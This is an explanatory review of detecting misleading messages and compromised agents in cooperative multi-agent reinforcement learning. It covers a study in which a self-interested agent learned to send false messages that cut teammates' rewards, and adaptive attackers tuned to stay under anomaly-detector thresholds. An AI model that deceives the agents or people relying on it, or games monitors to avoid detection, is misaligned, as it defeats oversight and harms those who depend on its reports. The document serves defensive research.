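# Detecting and filtering misleading messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning

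## How agents come to depend on messages, and how messages mislead them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, such as a warehouse floor, a road junction or a video game. Each agent has a policy, a learned rule that maps what it has seen and received to an action. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that later actions earn more of it. In many of these systems, the agents also send each other messages, usually vectors of numbers. A broken sensor, an intruder on the network or a teammate with a different goal can put false content into those messages, and an agent trained only with honest teammates will probably act on it.

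Researchers have developed two main kinds of defence. In agent-level anomaly detection, one agent watches another's behaviour and judges whether it is still normal. Communication filters remove, repair or down-weight suspicious messages before they affect a decision.

### Partial views and a shared reward

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the cooperative case by its reward: all agents receive the same one. The usual mathematical description is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, use a version with an explicit message channel. Its main parts are these:

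- The state *s* is the true condition of the environment, which no agent sees in full.
- Each agent gets an observation, its own partial view of the state.
- Each agent chooses an action. The joint action *a*, together with chance, determines the next state.
- Each agent sends a message, and a communication protocol turns the messages sent into the input that each receiver gets.
- The team earns one reward *R(s, a)* at each step.

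The team tries to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each agent has two policies. Its action policy, p(action | history, incoming messages), gives the probability of each action given what the agent has seen, done and received. Its message policy takes the same inputs and produces the message to send.

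The reward depends on the state and the actions, not on messages, so a message can affect the team's reward only by changing what a receiver does. A filter placed just before the receiver's decision can therefore, in principle, prevent all the harm a false message would cause.

*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows a typical order within each step. All agents observe, then broadcast their messages, and each agent receives the full set before choosing its action. In some earlier designs, messages arrive one step late.

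Most methods train the agents together and let them act separately. Amato explains that the algorithm may use any available information during training, including the true state and the other agents' policies. In deployment, each agent has only its own observations and the messages it receives, so it cannot check a message against the true state, which would immediately expose a false one.

Agents have a strong theoretical reason to rely on each other's messages. If messages are instantaneous, noiseless and carry no penalty, a team does best when every agent shares its observations at every step, which gives the team the same information as a single controller with everyone's sensors. Real channels rarely allow that much traffic, so agents learn what to send. In one influential 2016 method that Amato describes, messages are continuous numbers during training, and the learning signal passes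 back from the receiver's decision into the sender's network. Sender and receiver settle on a code that earns reward, but nobody specifies what its messages mean, so a person reading the numbers cannot easily tell a true message from a false one. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, still lists robustness under realistic communication conditions as a research gap in the field.

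### A search task with one false coordinate

Suppose that five drones search a 100-by-100-cell field for a radio beacon, and each drone sees five cells in every direction. One view covers 11 by 11 cells, so a drone on its own may need more than eighty views to cover the field. Four of the drones carry antennas that roughly locate the beacon, which is at (20, 30). They send the fifth drone the coordinates (20, 30), (21, 30), (19, 31) and (20, 29). The fifth drone's policy averages these coordinates, and the drone flies to (20, 30) and finds the beacon.

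If the last message instead reads (100, 29), the average moves to (40, 30), twenty cells from the beacon. The drone searches empty ground, and the whole team loses reward. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the same kind of example, in which an attacker learns to send extreme coordinates to a receiver that averages them. A smaller error can also mislead the drone. If the last message reads (44, 29), the average is (26, 30), which leaves the beacon one cell out of view, and a coordinate of 44 is not unusual in a field of this size.

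Averaging was sensible to learn because, when senders are honest and make independent errors, the average of four fixes tends to be more accurate than any single one. Training also gave no reward for doubting messages.

### Where false messages come from

A team will receive bad messages even if nobody attacks it, because sensors drift and radio links drop or garble messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes lossy communication as a prevalent problem in most real-world settings.

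An attacker can intercept a message between two agents and deliberately alter it in transit, while the sender keeps working normally. Encryption can protect the channel, but Sun and colleagues point out that it does not help when the attacker has broken into the sender, because the message is already false before it is encrypted.

Misleading messages can also originate with the sender. A compromised agent is a team member whose actions or messages no longer follow its trained policy. In the attack that Xue and colleagues study, the compromised agent keeps its original action policy and corrupts only its messages, which makes it hard to detect from its actions. A self-interested agent can do the same damage without being compromised, because its reward differs from the team's.

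A receiver usually cannot tell whether a misleading message comes from a fault or an attack. For this reason, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which concerns teams of language-model agents, puts faulty and adversarial senders in a single class. Sun and colleagues design their defence for deliberate attacks, reasoning that accidental errors are no worse.

Theorists have studied self-interested senders longer than any other source of misleading messages. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't reduce the sender's payoff and bind nobody. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that meaningful communication is not guaranteed when the parties' incentives diverge. Early experiments with learning agents were consistent with this. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), cheap talk helped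 agents negotiate when they cared about their joint result, but not when they were self-interested.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyzes a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. A shared random signal recovers 1.167 of the 2.667 points between uncoordinated play and the best cooperative outcome, and only changing the rewards can recover the rest. According to the paper, learned communication channels work well when all agents share one payoff and degrade as their rewards diverge.

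These results explain why communication between rivals may carry no information. They do not show what happens when a team learns to communicate honestly and one member's interests later change.

### How much the sender knows

The harm from a false message also depends on what its sender knows about the team. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) sets out a four-level scale. The right-hand column below applies it to the search task.

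| Level | What the sender knows | What it might send to the fifth drone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Nothing relevant; its messages serve no goal | A random or outdated coordinate |
| Naive | How the team encodes messages, how it acts, and how receivers combine normal messages; nothing about any check | (100, 29), because an extreme value moves the average furthest |
| Cautious | All of that, and that some check may exist, but not how it works | (44, 29), which lies within the normal range |
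| Omniscient | The team's communication and its check in full | The most harmful coordinate that the check lets through |

The omniscient level corresponds to what other researchers call an adaptive attacker, one that knows the defence and optimises against it. The scale measures a sender's knowledge and indicates little about its intent, except at the lowest level, where the sender has none. It is useful mainly for interpreting test results. A filter that stops random noise has passed the easiest test available, and its score on that test is almost no guide to how it would perform against an omniscient sender. Mitchell and colleagues want a defence to work as well as possible against naive and cautious senders, provided that it does not leave the team much more exposed to an omniscient one.

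### A self-interested agent that learned to send false messages

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) tested what happens when one member of a trained team starts to pursue its own reward. The three tasks took place on a grid, where each agent saw only its surroundings and could exchange messages with agents within a set distance.

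In the coverage task, six agents explored a 24-by-24 grid with obstacles in 40% of the cells. An agent earned a point whenever it entered a cell that no agent had visited before. Split coverage used a grid of the same size, divided down the middle by a wall with a single gap. All six agents started on the left, and only new cells on the right earned points. In path planning, sixteen agents moved through a small warehouse layout, each towards its own goal, and no two agents could occupy the same cell. An agent earned a point for every step it spent on its goal, up to 50.

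Each agent in these tasks received its own reward, unlike in the standard model, where the team shares a single reward. Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained the whole team to maximise the sum of these rewards, which produced a cooperative team with honest messages. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward, and froze the other agents' policies while it learned. The learning signal could pass through the message channel, so the new agent could learn how changing its messages affected its teammates' actions and whether this increased its own reward. Its reward included no term for deceiving or harming others.

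The table gives the average return per agent over 100 test episodes.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team, no messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Cooperative team, with messages | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| **Self-interested agent present, unable to send** | | | |
| Rest of the team | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Self-interested agent | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| **Self-interested agent present, able to send** | | | |
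| Rest of the team | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Self-interested agent | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| **After the rest of the team retrained** | | | |
| Rest of the team | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Self-interested agent | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

The ability to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. The path planning figure is the least certain because the silent agent's return varied widely between episodes (mean 17.8, standard deviation 19.8).

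Comparing the silent agent with the sending agent separates the effect of selfish movement from the effect of false messages. Selfish movement alone hurt the others little; in path planning, their average fell from 29.1 to 28.0. When the selfish agent also sent messages, their average fell to 8.9. The selfish agent finished 8.6 points above the honest team's average, while the fifteen others lost about 20 points each. In all three tasks, the misled teammates also earned less than members of a cooperative team that had never had messages, although that team also had no selfish member to compete with.

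Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an honest agent's observation from its message. When they applied it to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced maps of visited cells that did not match the true ones and, in path planning, a goal that was not the agent's own. This mismatch alone could mean that the agent was sending true information in a different encoding, but a further test makes that unlikely. In that test, they decoded what the receivers had inferred from all their messages, and found that the receivers were also wrong about which cells the team had visited.

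Competition for a limited resource seems to have been the cause. In another run, Blumenkamp and Prorok divided the grid completely, with the self-interested agent alone in one half and the others in the other half, and left the message channel open. The self-interested agent no longer competed with the others for cells. It learned to cover its own half, and whether it could send messages made no difference to any agent's return. This explanation also fits a 2007 experiment, cited in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), in which teams of robots that competed for food developed ways of misleading their rivals.

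The harm depended just as much on the other agents' policies being frozen. Once those agents could train again alongside the self-interested one, they recovered most or nearly all of what they had lost. Blumenkamp and Prorok say the team returned to its original performance, which is slightly overstated for coverage (60.8 against 67.1) but fair for the other two tasks. The self-interested agent then earned less than it had when it could not send messages at all, perhaps because its teammates had also adapted to how it moved.

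However, retraining is a weak defence outside the laboratory because it needs many more episodes with the misleading agent in the team, and a deployed team may not be able to run them. It also prepares the team for one particular sender. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case in which both sides keep learning for later work. Their team had no check for the sender to evade, so the experiment provides no evidence about cautious or omniscient senders.

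More recent systems have the same weakness. In tests from May 2026, Standen, Kim and Szabo (*Finding the Weakest Link*) severely reduced the performance, in several tasks, of trained teams that shared their raw observations. They did much less damage to teams that used a small learned vocabulary.

### What a check can use, and how to score it

A deployed team needs a check that works on senders it has never encountered. Most checks score each agent or message and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Making the threshold harder to pass lowers both the true positive rate (the share of abnormal cases flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of normal cases flagged).

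To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 means chance. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be unusable, because AUC includes performance at thresholds that produce far too many false alarms. In the coverage task, a test episode lasts 346 steps, so if each of the six agents checks the other five at every step, the team makes 10,380 checks per episode. A false positive rate of 1% would then produce about 104 false alarms in a team where nothing is wrong. If each alarm silences a teammate, the team loses good information every time.

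To judge whether a message is misleading, a receiver can start with the sender's actions. If it knows how a normal teammate behaves, it can predict the sender's next move and measure how well the actual move fits. This works when a fault or an attacker has changed the sender's behaviour. It fails when messages are altered in transit, or when a compromised agent still acts according to its trained policy.

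Comparing a sender's messages with its actions can expose some misleading messages. In path planning, the self-interested agent reported a false goal, but its movements would eventually have led somewhere else. A mismatch does not by itself show who is at fault, because an intruder who alters an honest sender's messages on the channel produces the same pattern.

Receivers can also check messages against each other. Nearby agents see overlapping areas, so their reports should agree. Mitchell and colleagues built a filter based on this idea and later tested it on the same coverage task. The comparison is of little use when only one agent can see the place in question, and it can fail badly when several false messages support each other.

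Finally, the receiver has its own observations and its memory of earlier steps. A drone that has just flown over a cell needs no report about it, and no other agent can alter what the drone's sensors recorded. But the receiver has the least evidence of this kind about places it has not seen, which are the places it needs messages about.

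## Detecting a compromised agent from its actions

A compromised agent can harm its team without sending a false message, for example by blocking a teammate's path. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) points out that filtering messages cannot undo this damage. But teammates can watch the agent and compare its actions with what a normal agent would do in the same situation.

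Kazari, Shereen and Dán, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, have built two detectors on this principle. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the first, for agents that choose from a short list of actions. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapted it to agents whose actions are continuous numbers, such as the force applied to a joint.

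In both designs, the agents watch each other without a central monitor. An observer must be able to see a teammate's actions or infer them, for instance from changes in the teammate's position, but it does not need access to the teammate's observations. The detectors learn only from normal episodes, so nobody has to predict what an attack will look like.

### Scoring a choice from a short list

Once the team's policies are fixed after training, each agent gets a predictor for each of its teammates. The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It uses what the agent has observed so far in the episode to estimate the probability of each action the teammate might take now. Kazari and colleagues trained their predictors on 20,000 episodes of normal play. If the team's policies later change, the predictors will need retraining.

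The observer then compares the prediction with what the teammate actually did. The normality score for one step is

z = log( probability of the action taken / probability of the likeliest action ).

Suppose a teammate can go left, go right or stay, and the predictor gives these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Going left scores log(0.7/0.7), which is 0. Going right scores log(0.2/0.7), or about −1.25, and staying scores log(0.1/0.7), or about −1.95.

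A single low score is weak evidence of compromise, because a normal teammate in this position would stay where it is one time in ten. The detector therefore averages the scores over the last *w* steps, or over all steps so far if there have been fewer than *w*. It raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. If every step were like the one above and the predictions were correct, a normal teammate would average about −0.45. One that chose at random would average −1.07, and one that always took the least likely action would average −1.95.

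Dividing by the probability of the most likely action accounts for the predictor's uncertainty. If the predictor gives all three actions a probability of one third, every choice scores 0, so the step is not evidence either way. Without the division, even a normal teammate would score −1.10 on such a step, and observers would raise alarms whenever a situation was hard to predict.

Both short and long averaging windows can delay detection. With a short window, a few unusual but innocent moves can pull the average down, so avoiding false alarms requires a low threshold, which takes longer to reach. The average over a long window is steadier but reacts slowly when an attack begins late. For example, after fifty normal steps averaging −0.45, a teammate that switches to the least likely action every time takes thirty more steps to pull the whole-episode average below −1. Kazari and colleagues averaged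 over the whole episode in their main tests.

### Results in battles, pursuit and foraging

The 2023 tests covered four tasks. Two were battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with teams of five and ten agents. In the third, three agents chased a prey, and in the fourth, five agents gathered four food items on an 8-by-8 grid. One agent in each team was compromised, and its teammates monitored its actions.

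Kazari and colleagues used two attacks from earlier research. In the worst-action attack, an attacker trained to minimise the team's reward controls the agent's actions. In the altered-observation attack, the attacker changes what the agent sees so that the agent's own policy chooses harmful actions. The two look alike to a teammate, who sees only the resulting behaviour. An episode counted as detected if any uncompromised agent raised an alarm at any step, so their false positive rate is a share of episodes, not of individual checks.

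| AUC of the 2023 detector | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents | Pursuit | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-action attack | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Altered-observation attack | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

In the ten-agent battle, where an episode could last 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to zero. When the attacks began at a random point in the first half of the episode, detection took about 20 steps or fewer.

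Detection took longer in the pursuit task, relative to its 25-step episodes. Kazari and colleagues attribute this to the number of available actions. A StarCraft agent has more than ten, and the predictor is often nearly certain that a normal agent would not take some of them, so an attacker that takes one stands out at once. A pursuit agent has only five, and they are about equally likely in the opening steps, so almost any action scores close to 0, whether or not the agent is compromised.

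### Scoring continuous actions

A robot's action may consist of several numbers, each able to take any value in a range. One way to reuse the 2023 detector is to divide each range into bins and treat every combination of bins as a separate action, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With three bins per number, an action of five numbers has 243 combinations, and one of nine has 19,683.

The 2025 detector instead predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which extends the bell curve to *d* dimensions, one for each number in an action. The network outputs a mean μ, which is the most likely action, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number usually varies and which numbers vary together. An action of nine numbers requires 54 outputs.

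The score has the same form as before, with probability densities in place of probabilities. The Gaussian is highest at its mean, so the score for an action *a* simplifies to

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) = −½ D².

Here D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the action is from the prediction in units of the expected spread. The same error therefore gives a larger distance when the predictor was more confident.

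If a normal teammate's actions follow the predicted Gaussian, this score has mean −d/2 and variance d/2, whatever the predictions are. The difference a − μ can be rescaled into *d* independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and D² is the sum of their squares. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so D² has mean d and variance 2d. Multiplying D² by −½ gives the score, which multiplies the mean by −½ and the variance by ¼.

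A normal teammate's behavior may vary a lot from step to step, but its average score stays at −d/2. The detector can therefore look only for a lasting shift away from that value.

### Adding up small deviations

Kazari and colleagues looked for such a shift with CUSUM (cumulative sum), a test from 1954. The standard version compares how probable the data are under the old and the new behaviour. Dán (2025) notes in *From Pixels to Policies* that this is difficult here because the new behaviour depends on the attack, which the defender does not know. The 2025 detector avoids this problem by testing only whether the average has moved.

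It keeps two running totals for each teammate. With m = −d/2 for the normal mean, σ = √(d/2) for the standard deviation and *k* for a small allowance, they are

- Lowₜ = max(0, Lowₜ₋₁ + (m − zₜ)/σ − k)
- Highₜ = max(0, Highₜ₋₁ + (zₜ − m)/σ − k)

Both totals start at 0, and an alarm sounds when either one passes its threshold. Under normal behaviour the deviations average out to 0, so subtracting the allowance at each step keeps pulling the totals back towards 0, but a lasting change makes them climb.

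For an action made up of two numbers, m = −1 and σ = 1. If each of the teammate's actions has a squared distance of 9 from the prediction, each step scores −4.5, which is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. With an allowance of 0.5, the low total rises from 0 by 3 per step and passes a threshold of 10 at the fourth step, when it reaches 12. A normal teammate takes an action at least this far from the prediction on about 1% of steps, so an alarm after a single such action would often be false, but several in a row are much less likely to happen by chance.

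The high total detects a teammate that is too predictable. In the same example, an agent that takes exactly the predicted action every time scores 0, which is one standard deviation above the mean. Its high total rises by 0.5 per step and passes 10 at step 21, so an attacker cannot avoid detection for long by always taking the most likely action. Raising the allowance to 1 would let the attacker escape this check, because the total would never rise.

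The proof that CUSUM is the best possible test assumes that the scores are independent. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that successive actions in an episode are not independent, so the support for using CUSUM here comes from the experiments.

### Results with continuous actions

The four tasks in the 2025 tests were:

- Multiwalker, in which five two-legged robots carry a package together
- Tag, a continuous version of the pursuit task
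- World Comm, in which four agents, one of them a leader, chase an opponent that can hide in forests
- Pistonball, in which ten pistons move a ball by rising and falling

In Multiwalker and Pistonball, agents could watch only the teammates next to them.

Each cell in the table gives the detector's AUC, followed by the team's average reward in brackets. The random attack picks actions at random, and the small-change attack slightly alters the actions the agent would have taken. The two adaptive attackers knew about the detector and tried to avoid it, and the second tried harder.

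| | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (−12.7) | (101.8) | (37.6) | (228.6) |
| Worst-action | 0.996 (−107.6) | 0.993 (64.9) | 0.995 (26.7) | 0.999 (83.1) |
| Random | 0.995 (−75.6) | 0.843 (68.1) | 0.677 (30.4) | 0.997 (202.1) |
| Small-change | 0.674 (−42.7) | 0.653 (90.4) | 0.884 (34.7) | 0.581 (215.1) |
| Adaptive, less stealthy | 0.929 (−96.9) | 0.988 (65.1) | 0.992 (27.8) | 0.907 (95.5) |
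| Adaptive, more stealthy | 0.954 (−89.6) | 0.968 (69.2) | 0.912 (30.1) | 0.876 (139.3) |

The new detector was nearly perfect against the most harmful attack in every task. The 2023 detector, adapted by sorting actions into bins, scored between 0.758 and 0.972 against the same attack. It did better than the new detector against small changes to actions in Tag (0.858) and World Comm (0.913), perhaps because a slight change can push an action into a different bin.

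Kazari and colleagues' results broadly, but not fully, support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In World Comm, the random attack caused about two thirds as much loss as the worst-action attack, yet the detector's AUC was only 0.677. In Tag, random actions did 91% of the worst-action damage, with an AUC of 0.843. In Multiwalker, the small-change attack caused almost a third as much loss as the worst attack and was hard to detect (0.674).

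The detector caught the most harmful attacks in fewer than five steps on average, even at a very low false positive rate, and immediately in Multiwalker. These times are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the 2025 average leaves out attacks that the detector missed, while the 2023 average counted them as lasting until the end of the episode.

The results also depend on the allowance. Against random actions in Multiwalker, the AUC was 0.85 with no allowance, 0.99 with an allowance of 0.5 and 0.55 with an allowance of 1. A defender who has to choose the allowance before seeing any attack may do worse than the results in the table.

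### Does normal behaviour fit a bell curve?

Modelling how the parts of an action vary together was essential. When Kazari and colleagues treated the parts as independent, the AUC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. A walking robot, for example, may move its two legs in a fixed relation to each other. A model that ignores this relation accepts any combination of leg movements, including ones that no working robot would make.

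To check the Gaussian assumption, they compared the average score of normal agents with the predicted −d/2 and found a close match in all four tasks (in Multiwalker, −2.010 against −2). But the average would be −d/2 for a distribution of any shape, as long as the predicted mean and covariance are correct. The match therefore shows that the network estimates the spread of actions well, but it is weak evidence that the actions are Gaussian.

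A single Gaussian can predict a teammate's action poorly when the teammate has two reasonable options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The Gaussian peaks between them, so the most likely predicted action is to hit the obstacle. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail in such cases. They add that the observing agent has too little information about what its teammate sees, and that the team might need a central monitor.

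### More than one compromised agent

Each predictor learns how one teammate normally behaves, and its score does not depend on how the observer rates anyone else. The detector should therefore still work when several agents are compromised. Kazari and colleagues tested it with two compromised agents in Multiwalker and Pistonball, and counted an attack as detected only when the observers had identified both agents. The AUCs in the two environments were 0.998 and 0.997, respectively, against worst-action attacks, and 0.997 and 0.983 against random ones.

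These attackers did not try to avoid detection, and only alarms from uncompromised agents counted. A real team would not know whose alarms to trust. In the tests, one alarm from any observer was enough to flag an agent, and under that rule a compromised agent could have a healthy teammate removed by accusing it. Kazari and colleagues mention requiring alarms from two or more observers, which would stop a single false accuser but not two working together.

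### When the attacker knows the detector

In their 2023 worst-case test, Kazari and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every observer's predictions and alarm thresholds. This is the omniscient level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. The attacker tried to do as much harm as possible while keeping its average scores above the thresholds.

In most tasks, the attacker had to behave more like a normal agent to avoid detection, and the more it did so, the better the team performed. This limited the harm an undetected attack could do.

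Foraging was the exception, where an attacker did as much harm as the worst-action attack but the detector caught this attacker only about 20% of the time. The same detector had an AUC of 0.979 against the worst-action attack in this task.

Kazari and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The agents' observations may have had too little in common for what one agent saw to be a good guide to what another should do. Or the task may have required such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour could ruin the result. For instance, if two agents must reach a food item together, one that regularly arrives a step late can prevent them from collecting it while appearing to do its job. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and both may be.

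A later theoretical result helps to explain why stealth usually limits harm and why it sometimes does not. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, proved that if two policies for the same agent lead to different team rewards, their actions must also differ by a minimum amount. This minimum grows with the square of the difference in reward, multiplied by (1 − γ)²/2, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 the multiplier is only 0.00005, so the bound allows a moderate loss of reward with very little visible change in behaviour. The proof also assumes that agents can observe the full state, which they cannot do in most of these tasks. These two limitations match the explanations for the foraging result, which were that small changes are enough to make precise tasks fail and that observers with partial views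 may miss them.

The same paper contains further evidence that foraging is unusual. Kazari and Dán tested teams with no special defence against attackers that gave different weight to stealth. In a five-agent StarCraft battle, the team won none of its games against an attacker that ignored stealth, 10% against a fairly stealthy one and 38% against a stealthier one. In a larger version of the foraging task, where the best possible reward is 1, the team earned 0.24 against each of the first two attackers and 0.35 against the third, so the fairly stealthy attacker did as much damage as the one that ignored stealth.

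Tests like these can reveal a detector's weaknesses, but a detector that passes them may still fail against a better attacker. In the 2025 results for Tag, for example, the more stealthy adaptive attacker was supposed to represent the worst case of an attacker that does harm while avoiding detection. Purely random actions did slightly more harm, leaving the team with a reward of 68.1 rather than 69.2, and were much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.843 rather than 0.968.

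### After the alarm

Detecting a compromised agent helps only if the team can respond. In a test Dán reported in October 2025, a team that detected the attack and responded won 36% of its games. An undefended team won none, and an idealised team that had trained against the same attacker won 75%.

The comparison figures match those that Kazari and Dán later published for the worst-action attack in the five-agent StarCraft battle, so the two tests were probably the same. If they were, a different approach has since done much better. Kazari and Dán trained a team against attackers of four levels of severity, and each agent continually estimated which teammate was compromised and how badly. That team won 72% of its games under this attack and 98% without an attack. Its agents could adjust their behavior while still uncertain, so they never had to classify a teammate as compromised.

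In the foraging task, however, even that team fell to 0.35 on the reward scale under the worst-action attack. Knowing that a teammate is compromised does not make up for the loss of its work.

### A sender that lies but acts normally

All these detectors score actions, so they get almost no evidence from a sender that lies but otherwise acts as usual, as in the attack that Xue and colleagues study. In the search task, a drone could send the fifth drone a false coordinate while flying its usual route, and every observer would give it a normal score. An honest sender would also score normally if an intruder altered its message in transit.

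A self-interested agent is easier to detect if its new goal also changes how it moves. An observer might have noticed the agent's movements in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, but nobody ran an action-based detector on the team of agents. The agent's selfish movement, not its false messages, would have triggered any alarm.

Neither KTH detector has been tested on false messages alone. The closest test is World Comm, in which a leader directs its team. The leader's action consists of nine numbers, four more than the other agents' actions, and the extra numbers are presumably signals to the team. The expected score for this task is −4.5, the value for nine numbers, so the compromised agent was probably the leader. If so, the attacks may have included false signals, but they also changed the leader's movements, and the results do not separate the two.

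*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) provides more direct evidence from traffic control. It tested detectors on simulated road networks in which each agent ran the traffic lights at one junction and exchanged learned messages with its neighbours. The main detector combined a summary of how each agent moved between situations and actions with information about how it used its communication links, then looked for agents that differed from the rest.

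On a network of 100 junctions, the detector did well when compromised agents behaved strangely. The average AUC was 0.905 for traffic lights stuck on one setting and 0.889 for groups of compromised junctions that all favoured the same setting. The detector did poorly when the attack corrupted an agent's inputs but left its policy unchanged. The AUC was 0.571 for reversed queue information and 0.541, close to chance, for random sensor noise.

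Detecting an agent with corrupted inputs is similar to detecting one that lies. The agent acts as a normal agent would if those inputs were correct, so its behaviour follows a normal pattern. A simple check for unusual observations did slightly better on these two attacks (0.628 and 0.607), but it requires access to the agent's inputs, which teammates often do not have.

In Murimi's best results, with 10 of the 100 agents stuck on one setting, the detector's AUC was 0.982. Despite this high AUC, on average between two and three of the ten agents it flagged were uncompromised, even though it was given the number to flag. Cutting the communication links of flagged agents did not reliably improve traffic, and in one case with noisy sensors it made traffic significantly worse.

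### Could the deceived receiver give the lie away?

A false message has its effect by changing the receiver's actions, so those actions might show that something is wrong even when the sender's actions look normal. The KTH papers do not test this, and the next two paragraphs are inference.

Suppose the fifth drone starts at (20, 90) and should fly straight to the beacon at (20, 30). If the false message moves its target to (40, 30), its course is off by about 18 degrees. A teammate that knows roughly where the beacon is would see an unlikely movement, and the drone's normality score would fall. But the alarm would flag the fifth drone, which is the victim. The smaller lie, which moves the target to (26, 30), puts the course off by less than 6 degrees. The drone would still miss the beacon, but the error may be too small for anyone to notice.

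The observer may also have received the false message. If its predictor takes messages into account, it will then predict that the fifth drone will fly to the wrong place, so the drone's behaviour will look entirely normal. This is more likely when agents broadcast messages to the whole team, which is common.

When a failure spreads between agents, a detector can blame the wrong one. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, attacked one agent's actions and tried to identify which agent had failed first. Their method starts by flagging the earliest agent whose policy becomes unusually sensitive to small changes in what it observes. In one episode, the attack on agent 3 began at step 5, but the first alarm, at step 7, was for agent 1, which had not been attacked but had reacted more strongly than agent 3.

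In tests by Shefin and colleagues, the first alarm identified the right agent 84.0% to 99.1% of the time. A second stage then traced influence backwards, using a network that estimates how each agent's actions affect the others' results. When the first alarm was wrong, this stage found the true source in 40.1% to 70.8% of cases. The researchers assumed a single source and tested harmful actions, not false messages. A similar method might trace a receiver's strange behaviour back through the messages it received, but they did not test this.

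The receiver can also monitor the payoffs it gets when it follows the messages. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, studied this in a repeated game where a trusted source recommends an action to each player, much as a navigation service suggests routes to drivers. An attacker takes over the source and sends recommendations that hurt one player, which sees only its own payoffs. They showed that a form of CUSUM applied to those payoffs is close to the best possible test when false alarms are heavily penalized. They also derived how an attacker can best balance harm against the risk of detection. In a simulated road network, the test limited the victim's losses.

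Here the receiver detects false messages without watching the sender at all. However, this requires that the players repeat the same game, that their actions do not change the situation they face next, and that the victim knows what payoffs to expect when the source is honest. A team of learning agents rarely meets these conditions. In the 2025 tests, Kazari and colleagues had each agent look for anomalies in its own observations. Even against the worst-action attack, this method reached an AUC of only 0.61 on Multiwalker and 0.55 on Tag.

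## Checking a message against what its sender does

The KTH detectors had to predict a teammate's actions without knowing what the teammate could see. A message can supply some of that information. If a drone in the search task reports the beacon at (100, 29), its teammates can work out where an honest drone with that information would fly and compare that with where the sender goes.

Suppose the sender is at (20, 80) and reports that the beacon is at (100, 29). A drone that believed this report would head for (100, 29), but one that knew the beacon was at (20, 30) and wanted to reach it would fly about 57 degrees off that course. For the smaller lie, (44, 29), the difference is about 25 degrees, which a teammate could still notice.

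A single mismatch between a sender's message and its actions is weak evidence that the message was misleading, because honest agents sometimes act unexpectedly. Most defences that check for mismatches therefore keep a trust value for each sender and update it as evidence comes in.

### How far one mismatch should lower trust

Bayes' rule gives the correct update when the probabilities are known. Suppose a receiver is 90% sure that a sender is honest, so its trust is 0.9. After a certain message, an honest sender would take the expected action with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.2. A mismatch therefore has probability 0.2 if the sender is honest and 0.8 if it is not. After one mismatch, trust becomes

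(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

A second mismatch lowers trust to 0.36 and a third to 0.12. If the sender had taken the expected action at the start, it would have risen to 0.97.

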